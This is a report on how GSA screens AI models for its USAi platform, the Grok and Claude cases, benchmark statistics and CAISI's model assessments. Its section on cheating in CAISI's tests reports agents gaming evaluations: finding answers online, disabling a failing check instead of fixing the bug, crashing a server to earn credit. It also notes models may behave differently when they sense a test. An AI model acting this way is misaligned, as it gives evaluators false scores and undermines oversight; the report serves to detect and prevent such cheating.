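GSA approves models by "family", meaning a group of related versions from one developer. For example, Whitman said that GSA would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, then take the results to a safety board and ask whether the family met its standards. Approving families saves work when developers release new versions every few months, but a new version can behave differently from earlier ones. GSA has not explained how much it retests when a developer adds a version to a family.

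The safety team does the testing, and in Whitman's account a "safety board" judges the results. That board may or may not be GSA's AI Governance Board, which sets "risk tolerance thresholds" and oversees the AI Safety Team, according to GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025). The Governance Board's stated job is to review GSA's own uses of AI, not to decide what other agencies may try on USAi. A GSA official also told FedScoop that the safety teams reviewing models for the platform are specific to USAi.

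Under GSA's internal AI directive, the chief AI officer sets up and chairs both the Governance Board and the Safety Team. Whitman was also GSA's chief data officer, whose office made the reported decision on Grok in September 2025. The same person therefore seems to have been responsible for the platform, the testers and the office that ruled on their results. This makes the screening less independent than the words "team" and "board" might suggest, though such overlap is common enough in a small program and doesn't show that anyone distorted a result.

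By October 2026, GSA was listing a Governance Board and an Oversight Committee, both with "SI" in their names after the September executive order. The committee develops a "risk rubric" to sort proposed uses of AI. GSA does not appear to have published the rubric or a scoring guide for models.

Here is roughly what is public about the screening:

| Part of the process | What GSA has disclosed | What it has not |
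| --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | "Evaluation sets" exist | Their names, size and contents |
| Safety | Hate speech is one subject | The full list of harms |
| Red-teaming | Tests with different system prompts | The prompts, and which configuration counts |
| Scoring | Agencies can see scores | Who or what grades the answers, and the formula |
| Approval | By model family, after review | The pass mark, and when a new version needs a new test |

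### The bias scores

Agency administrators can see some of the results, which officials said cover cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias. In September 2025, David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said the platform shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, 2025).

Shive said the testing relies on NIST controls and commercial tools, but he did not specify which controls or tools. So USAi already used some NIST material six months before the agreement with CAISI.

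The scores are hard to interpret from outside. Shive spoke of bias in the people who write software and in training data, but did not say whether the score measures political slant, different treatment of demographic groups or something else. A ranking also doesn't show whether the model with the lowest score is much better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them, or whether all of them are too biased for a particular use.

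Shive said GSA applies these analyses "when our users are using the tools". If the scores depend partly on live use, an office that asks about immigration policy could get a different score for the same model than an office that asks about spreadsheets. The scores would be more relevant to each office but harder to compare across agencies.

Shive said that each agency, not GSA, decides how much risk to accept, and that agencies have "an obligation to not just blindly trust what comes out of the market". GSA keeps each agency's usage data separate and cannot see it.

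### Grok

xAI seemed close to a GSA deal in June 2025. GSA employees met company representatives on June 4, and FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website included the phrase "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July, xAI announced that its products were on GSA's Schedule, formally the Multiple Award Schedule. Whitman was still talking about the evaluation of Grok 3 and 4 as unfinished in August. At least some of the contract paperwork thus came before the test results.

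Grok posted antisemitic messages in July. In mid-August, Wired reported that GSA had planned to announce a OneGov deal with xAI like those it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the plan fell through. Two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason. USAi launched on August 14 without Grok. GSA said it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

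Six weeks later, on September 25, 2025, GSA announced a deal with xAI that let agencies buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027, the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement at the time. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, a GSA official said that the safety team had meanwhile analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team tried to reproduce the July failures, looked for their root cause and tested for systematic bias. It passed the results to the chief data officer's office, which concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

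The official gave no scores and didn't say whether the team had reproduced the failures. The official also didn't list Grok 4 Fast among the models tested, although the contract includes it. Approval by model family might explain the omission.

Grok still did not appear on USAi. Later in 2025, Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed its absence to ongoing internal safety testing.

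The most detailed account came on February 27, 2026, in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely because of safety concerns. A GSA team studying AI had concluded in a report to top agency officials that Grok's safety failures went beyond edge cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In the weeks before the article, GSA officials were also told to put xAI's logo on USAi. The site showed the logo but did not offer Grok.

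Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's buying arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's. He said GSA had "followed established procedures" and was determined to "keep it on schedule". The last phrase probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, in which case he was defending the contract without addressing the question of USAi. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

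GSA cleared Grok 4 in September but had circulated such a warning by February. The phrase "unguarded configurations" suggests that both findings could be right. GSA has written suggested prompts that federal staff can use to tell a chatbot to stay neutral, factual and nonpartisan, and Grok may have met the guidelines with instructions of that kind and failed without them. It is also possible that the testers found new problems or tested a newer version, or that people inside GSA disagreed. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the report itself.

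The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, also found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with Claude and other models, according to the same Journal report on a classified review from November 2024. The Pentagon still agreed in February 2026 to use Grok in classified systems. In a March 15 letter, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had required xAI to address the concerns raised by GSA and the NSA (Warren, 2026).

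The OneGov contract is due to run until March 2027, and there is no sign that GSA has added Grok to USAi since the February report. Few civilian agencies seem to want the model. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) counted more than 400 entries in the 2025 federal AI inventories that named a vendor. Only three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. The count is little help in judging the effect of GSA's screening, because Grok's contract began only in late September 2025 and agencies had a few months at most to adopt it before the year ended.

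### Claude

Claude entered quickly through the ordinary route. GSA added it to the Multiple Award Schedule on August 5, 2025, along with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A $1 OneGov deal followed on August 12, and Claude was on USAi when the platform launched two days later. It had presumably passed the three evaluations, but GSA published no results.

A dispute over terms of use ended this. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic's rules prohibited using the model to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. xAI had agreed to permit every lawful use of its model, but Anthropic refused to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on February 26, 2026, that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

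The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and the Schedule, and Gruenbaum said that the OneGov deal was over (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). In its announcement, GSA cited the president's directive as its reason and did not mention any test of Claude. Its administrator, Edward Forst, spoke of the need for "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". The Wall Street Journal happened to publish its report on Grok the same day.

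Agencies had to replace Claude quickly. The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than Claude's. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had about a week, until March 6, to move them and find out whether they still worked.

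Anthropic sued. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the ban and barred the government from enforcing the Pentagon's designation of the company as a "supply chain risk" (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). On April 3, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic to its earlier status.

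Lin also voided the designation in a 59-page order. The judge found that it punished the company for publicly criticizing the administration and was not a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The government said it would appeal.

By August 2026 the $1 deal was back in effect. Anthropic extended it by a month in September, and on October 27 GSA announced a replacement with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase. Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) noted that the company's legal battle with the Pentagon was still going on. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) said that the company's usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's own figure suggests that the ban did little lasting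 damage to Claude's use in civilian government.

### How far test results decide

The table shows each model's status at four points in time. "Contract" means a OneGov deal, and for Claude from April 2026 it also includes its restored place on the Schedule.

| Date | Grok: contract | Grok: on USAi | Claude: contract | Claude: on USAi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 14, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
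| September 25, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| February 27, 2026, after the order | Yes | No | No | No |
| April 3, 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | Yes |

Grok's case is fairly good evidence that GSA does not require a model to be on USAi before offering it under contract. For at least five months, GSA offered Grok to agencies under contract but not on its own platform. The contract dates and the lists of models on USAi are public, so this evidence doesn't depend on leaks.

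It is less certain that test results caused the gap, because that claim comes mainly from reporters' unnamed sources. A missing security authorization might also have contributed. Reuters reported in May 2026 that xAI had only recently begun seeking high-level authorization from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. But GSA could already access Grok 3 through Microsoft's cloud, so this explanation seems weaker than the Journal's.

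The only finding reported when GSA signed the contract was favorable, so it would go too far to say that GSA defied its own tests by signing. But GSA kept the contract after its team circulated the warning. Whether that was reckless depends on how Grok performed with a proper system prompt, which is unknown.

A president's order caused Claude's removal, and a judge's order caused its return. Nobody has reported that testing played a part in either. But the case is a poor guide to GSA's ordinary decisions, because an order to every agency would override any screening process, however rigorous. Tests also can't settle everything a buyer cares about. They can measure how often a model refuses a request, but they can't determine whether a vendor's restrictions are acceptable to the military.

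These two cases may also be unrepresentative, because they are known only through the controversy they caused. By September 2025 USAi also offered models from Amazon and Microsoft, which had not been among the four companies at launch. GSA may have admitted them purely on their test results, and no one would have had a reason to leak it. If GSA quietly rejected another model, the public would probably not know. Two cases can show that contracts, platform access and test results do not always match, but not how often this happens.

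A bad enough screening result can probably keep a model off USAi, at least for a while, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the model will stay there. A contract is possible either way, so an agency should be careful about reading a model's OneGov deal as a sign that it passed GSA's screening for the platform.

This matters most for models that are on contract but not on USAi. GSA shows its evaluations to administrators on the platform, so an agency thinking of paying 42 cents for Grok presumably can't look up Grok's scores there, even though GSA's testers had written a report about the model's safety problems. The agency would have to ask GSA or run its own tests. The Department of Veterans Affairs seems to have made its own judgment. In April 2026 it turned down xAI's bid to build a Grok-powered product, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met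 the department's requirements.

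## Automated benchmarks and their statistical error

Whether an agency asks GSA for a model's scores or runs its own tests, most of the numbers it sees will probably come from automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. These tests are easy to repeat, but people can easily misread the results. A six-point lead on 200 tasks can be fairly good evidence that one model is better than another, or hardly any evidence, and the two total scores alone don't show which.

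CAISI's main guidance on the subject is NIST AI 800-2, the draft that was open for comment when GSA and CAISI announced their agreement. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who build, deploy or test AI, but also wanted comments from procurement specialists. The draft describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or money, as many agency offices are.

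NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. *Best Practice* (2026), a July guide that builds on the draft, still links to the January version. The guide is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

### From a question to a score

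Suppose an office wants a model to extract the applicant's name, the amount requested and the project dates from grant applications. It wants to know which of several available models does this best.

The tester first writes down what the test should measure and why. "Reading grant applications" is too vague because it combines two skills, reading the text of a bad scan and finding the right figure among several. A single poor score for both wouldn't show which one failed. The International Network advises testers to define the skill precisely, state what they are leaving out, and measure each part of the skill separately.

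Testers then choose the tasks, often starting with a survey of the many public benchmarks included in free testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot. They should read some of the questions, because a benchmark called "document understanding" might consist entirely of clean, typed receipts. They also need to check that the tasks are varied, numerous enough, and neither too easy nor too hard to reveal differences between the models.

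The tester next fixes the protocol, which covers the prompt, the tools the model may use, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. Using the same prompt for every model can put some at a disadvantage, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. The International Network's solution is to score every model's answers in the same way but allow different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. An office that plans to use a standard prompt whichever model it buys should probably test with that prompt. If it instead plans to tune the prompt for the model it buys, it should put equal effort into tuning for every candidate.

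Tuning can also inflate a score, because someone who tries thirty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and they seem wasteful for a small test, since 200 tasks would leave only about 50 for the final score. Tuning on 30 and scoring on 170 would usually make more sense.

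Once the protocol is settled, the tester runs a few tasks to catch bugs, and then the full set. The tester should log all of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company serving it and all the settings. Without these records, nobody can later work out why a score changed.

A simple program can score an amount or a date by comparing it with an answer key. For a summary, testers often use another language model as a judge and give it a detailed rubric. People should grade a sample of the same summaries to check the judge's scores.

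The report should include the settings, the uncertainty and, ideally, the result on each task. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), points out that what evaluators disclose now varies with their position and interests. A developer selling a model has different reasons to publish than a government tester does.

### Choices that change the ranking

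Even the rule for combining repeated attempts can reverse a ranking. For example, a hypothetical Model C solves the same 60% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while a hypothetical Model D has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Scoring rule | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over single attempts | 60% | 50% |
| At least one of three attempts is right | 60% | 87.5% |
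| All three attempts are right | 60% | 12.5% |

D wins under the middle rule, which testers call pass@3. That rule suits work where answers are easy to check, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't. For a system that processes applications unattended, the last row is closer to what the office cares about, and C wins easily there. C's failures are also easier to manage, because staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

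Real models behave somewhat like D. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, covering more than 500 benchmark runs with five runs per task. The same AI agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily across models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They asked NIST to make reliability a design principle for evaluations, alongside comparability, realism, cost and getting the best performance out of a model.

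Other settings matter for similar reasons:

- **Wording.** The Princeton researchers found that rephrasing a request without changing its meaning can make an agent fail. If one model is more sensitive to wording than another, the choice of prompt can decide which comes first.
- **Reasoning effort.** Many models can spend more computing on an answer, which generally improves it and raises the cost. A vendor's score at the highest setting says little about the cheap setting an agency can afford.
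- **Serving.** Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in, so its abilities can differ materially between hosts. An agency should test a model through the same host its staff will use.
- **Tools.** CAISI discovered that it had been running a popular coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either.

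Setting the model's randomness ("temperature") to zero doesn't remove all variation either, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A second CAISI publication, NIST AI 800-3 of February 2026, covers the statistics. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The grants office will not see last year's applications again, so it almost certainly wants generalized accuracy.

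Say a model gets 160 of 200 tasks right in a single run, which is p = 0.8 with n = 200. If the tasks are a random sample of the wider population, the standard error of the score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, which is roughly how far a score like this typically falls from the model's generalized accuracy. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 80% it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%.

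If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy on those 200 tasks is exactly 80%, with no error to estimate. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points either way, because another 200 tasks might have been easier or harder.

Most models fall somewhere between perfectly consistent and purely random. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model gets task i right in one run, and suppose it takes the whole test k times. For generalized accuracy, the squared standard error is then:

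[variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k] / n

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets, and the tester needs more tasks to shrink the first. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so the first term drops out and enough runs can make the error as small as the tester likes.

NIST illustrated the two terms with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Their scores on the table problems varied less when a question was repeated, but more from one question to another, than their scores on the logic problems. By the formula above, a tester with money left should add more table questions but run the logic questions more times.

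Much of 800-3 is about a technique called a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form it assumes that

log(p/(1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results. NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. It gave accuracy estimates similar to a simple average but with narrower intervals, at the price of more assumptions.

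The difficulty estimates may be the more useful product for someone building a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for models. Staff who write a test for their own office may well also misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. A question with a strange difficulty estimate might also contain a mistake.

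### Is model A better than model B?

Suppose two models each take the same 200-task test once. Model A gets 160 tasks right (80%) and model B gets 148 right (74%), a gap of 6 percentage points.

One way to analyze this is to treat the scores as independent samples, as if each model had taken its own test. A's standard error is 2.8 points and B's is 3.1. Independent errors combine as √(2.8² + 3.1²), which is 4.2 points, and 1.96 times that is about 8, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 14 points. That range includes zero, so the models could be equally good, or B could be slightly better.

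But the models took the same test, and the tester can compare them task by task:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A right** | 140 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 32 |

Each task counts as +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average is (20 − 8)/200, or 6 points, the same gap as before. The variance of these scores is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364, which makes the standard error √(0.1364/200), or 2.6 points. The paired interval is about 1 to 11 points, and this time it excludes zero.

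Both analyses use the same data, but only the second separates the models. Much of the uncertainty in each model's score comes from which tasks happened to be selected for the test. If the test included many bad scans, both scores would fall, and most of that effect would cancel when the tester subtracted one score from the other. The first analysis treats the scores as independent, so it misses this cancellation and counts the shared variation twice.

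The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the analysis that assumes independence leaves out the last term. Here the covariance per task is 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.108, where 0.70 is the share of tasks both models solved. Including the covariance term cuts the variance by more than half.

The 172 tasks on which the models had the same result don't favor either one, so they can be ignored. A won 20 of the other 28. If the models were equally good, each of the 28 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen only about 4% of the time.

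Pairing doesn't always help this much. If A alone had solved 42 tasks and B alone 30, with 118 solved by both, the totals would still be 160 and 148, but the paired interval would be about −2 to 14 points. The benefit depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. The totals don't show this, so an agency has good reason to ask GSA or a vendor for the result on each task. With only the totals, it would need about 375 tasks per model, instead of 200, for the interval around a 6-point gap to exclude zero.

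Even the paired result has an interval that reaches down to 1 point, so the advantage may be too small to justify a higher price. USAi also offers many models, and comparing them all can produce false differences. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level by chance. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, a forum post about a small team's mathematics benchmark, recommends treating near-ties as "similar for now" and deciding on cost and fit, which seems right for most office work.

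### Errors that more tasks don't fix

All these intervals cover only random error. If the test favors one model for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure, adding tasks narrows the interval but doesn't correct the bias.

The best-known problem of this kind is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. Even training on questions in the same format can raise a score above what the model would get on new material. The usual remedy is to keep the questions or answers private.

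NIST is building a service around that idea. Under the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation program (NIST, 2026), data owners can submit unreleased datasets and a task for each, and NIST will run companies' models on them in a closed environment. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive unclassified government data. The program started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. All three involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, so the program has little to offer a grants office yet.

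A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the top models all score too high for it to separate them. If one model gets 196 of 200 tasks right and another gets 194, two mistakes in the answer key could explain the whole gap. A test that every model fails is no help in choosing between them either.

Automated graders make mistakes too, and these distort a comparison most when they affect one model more than another. Suppose the grader accepts only amounts in the form "$50,000", and A writes "50,000 dollars" in a tenth of its correct answers. A loses 16 of its 160 points and drops to 72%, while B stays at 74%. B now ranks above A because of a formatting difference that a person would have ignored.

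A wrong answer key can distort other measurements more than it distorts accuracy. Princeton University researchers tested whether agents could tell which of their answers were correct. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, were wrong, so agents that were confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at judging its own answers.

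Judge models need to be checked against people, and a modest amount of human grading can also be used to correct the score. Prediction-powered inference, one technique the International Network recommends, does this. In a simple version, the judge grades every answer and people grade a random sample of them. If the judge's average is 83% but its grades on the sample averaged 4 points higher than the people's, the corrected estimate is 79%. The correction has its own standard error, which depends mainly on how many answers people graded and how often the judge was wrong.

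The International Network also warns that automation can influence what testers choose to measure. Checking whether a summary includes the right dollar amount is much easier than checking whether it left out a detail a program officer needed, so testers tend to shift toward checking dollar amounts.

Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Testers can check whether a model mentions being tested, but a model that doesn't mention it may still be reacting to the cue. There is no established way to measure this effect yet.

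### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

AI agents, which use tools over many steps, can also get undeserved credit by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published in December 2025, reports what CAISI found when it searched the logs of its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model "knew" it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

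They divide the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test. Unlike the training problem above, this can happen with questions written after the model's release. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How agents got credit | Share of logs (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
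| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, known security flaws (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes the cases behind these rates. In one Cybench run, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of the puzzle, searched it for text in the format of the secret answer, and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check fail, but it turned off the check instead. In a CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system counted that as a success.

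Most of the rates are low, but they are averages over several models and can hide a larger effect on one of them. The 0.2% rate for disabled checks and similar tricks comes from five solutions, all from o4-mini. Those five are 1% of the 498 tasks that o4-mini attempted, enough to change its rank among models with similar scores. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so a single loophole could add almost 7 points to the score of any model that found it, and several models found the same loopholes.

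The rates are also lower bounds, because CAISI's review could have missed some cheating. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so AI models did the first pass. Three models read each log with a list of known tricks and the intended solution, and rated their confidence, from 1 to 10, that cheating had occurred. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of 5 or more, and people confirmed each successful one.

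Failed attempts were much more common. In one Cybench analysis, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret answer from hints in the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. Other models edited their own copy of a target's source code, which had no effect on the real target.

Outside groups have found larger effects. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and blocking the site lowered their performance by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more, according to NIST's *Background*. CAISI's logs come from 2025 and earlier models, so its cheating rates may well be too low for the models agencies use now.

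In response, CAISI took its coding tests offline and limited its hacking tests to approved sites and software downloads. It also rewrote its instructions to models. Its Cybench prompt did not prohibit models from looking up the answers, and its CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the software and inspect it. CAISI has continued to work on log review, and NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* argues that evaluators need shared practices for it as agents work for longer on their own.

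Cheating is less of a risk for an office testing a model on grant applications, because a model that only reads text and replies has few ways to cheat. The risk is higher if the office tests an agent that can open files. CAISI once left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, and agents found it. An answer key stored in the same shared folder as the applications would be easier to find.

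### Testing on an agency's own documents

Even if model A's 80% came from a public benchmark of forms with no contamination and a reliable grader, the interval of 74.5% to 85.5% would apply only to forms like those in the benchmark. If the grants office receives faxed pages, handwritten budgets and its own program codes, A's accuracy there could be 60% or 90%, and adding more questions to the benchmark would not determine the actual figure.

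The score also counts every mistake equally, though an extra zero in a budget could do much more harm than a misspelled name. It does not show whether the model can flag the applications it is likely to get wrong, which most agents in the Princeton study could not do. The researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be fine when a person works with the system but inadequate when it runs alone.

An agency can answer much of this with a custom test, and USAi is a natural place to run one. It isn't entirely clear whether agencies can write their own tests in the console. Whitman said they could, but USAi mentions only the USAi team's tests under "custom evaluation tools". If they can't, an agency could still send its tasks through the platform's API and score the answers itself.

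Staff at the grants office might draw 550 recent applications at random, since a hand-picked set would probably contain too many tidy or memorable ones. Two people would fill in the answer key independently, note how often they disagree and settle the differences. The office would use 50 applications to tune the prompt and run the other 500 through each model once, using the settings that staff will have.

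If the models disagree about as often as A and B did, a test of 500 tasks has about an 85% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. With 200 tasks, the chance is about 50%. The same arithmetic applies to the 500 closed disability claims in the earlier example of a benefits agency.

Scores for small subgroups are less certain. If only 20 of the 500 applications are handwritten and a model reads 14 of them correctly, its score on handwriting is 70%, give or take 20 points. An office that worries about handwriting should include more handwritten applications in the test, then weight the results to match the normal mix when it calculates the overall score.

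NIST's August 2026 draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) offers a structure for tests like this. An organization starts from its objectives and picks "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. In the grants case, one event might be the automated run on 500 applications, and another might be program officers' review of the worst mistakes.

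Confidential records are an obstacle if the office wants outside help. Nine days after the GSA announcement, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data across organizations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. If they succeed, CAISI might be able to help an agency test a model on tax or medical files without receiving them.

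As with the disability claims, the office can rerun the same applications when the vendor changes the model. If it has kept the result for each application, it can compare each new result with the old one. If the new version corrects 15 errors but makes 14 new ones, the score rises by only 0.2 points. Staff would still need to review the 14 new errors, because they have learned to trust the old model in those cases.

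## CAISI's published assessments of particular models

CAISI has published detailed assessments of several models, which combine benchmarks with cost comparisons, attempts to hijack or misuse the model and, in some cases, tests for political censorship. Every model assessment since 2025 in NIST's list of the center's publications is about a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. An agency without time to build its own test may therefore not find an assessment focused on the model it is considering.

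### An early example: OpenAI's o1

The center published a test of an American model, OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had tested the model before its release. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development. It compares o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

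The US institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking puzzles. o1 solved 18 of them (45%) at least once, and the next best model solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every puzzle the other models solved, so it differed from the runner-up only by the four extra puzzles it solved. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that the same model would solve all four puzzles on which they differed. On the UK institute's software engineering tasks, o1 did worse than the best comparison model, scoring 50% against 67%. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the others, except for some extra skill at cryptography puzzles.

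US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their full technical report that their comparisons were "inappropriate for comparing the suitability of models for real-world use cases", a warning that still matters for agencies. The software that turned the models into agents may have suited some better than others, they explained, and they mostly hadn't controlled for what each model cost to run.

Some of the published numbers are uncertain. On the UK's "cybersecurity apprentice" puzzles, the online summary lists o1 at 36% and the best comparison model at 46%, but the technical report lists both at 46%.

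### What CAISI tested in the Chinese models

The four main assessments since then cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first covered three DeepSeek models. The others covered Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek's later V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI.

| Assessed | Published | American models compared | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
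| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19, including security and censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8, plus a censorship test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9, plus security and safeguard tests |

(The GPT models are OpenAI's, as is gpt-oss, which is open-weight. Opus and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's.)

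CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled instead of sending questions to the companies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported this for the first DeepSeek assessment. The results therefore describe the downloadable models and may not match the behavior of DeepSeek's own app.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most complete description of the setup. CAISI used the compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to serve, with the settings Z.ai recommended, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its configuration. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A 5-point difference would be larger than most of the gaps between models on those tests.

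### Capability scores

In September 2025, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

Kimi K2 Thinking followed the same pattern. CAISI found it nearly level with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%), and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. But it solved only 40% of the Cybench hacking puzzles, against 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI called Kimi a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which seems fair. Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, the test of known security flaws, but CAISI's version has only 15 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks.

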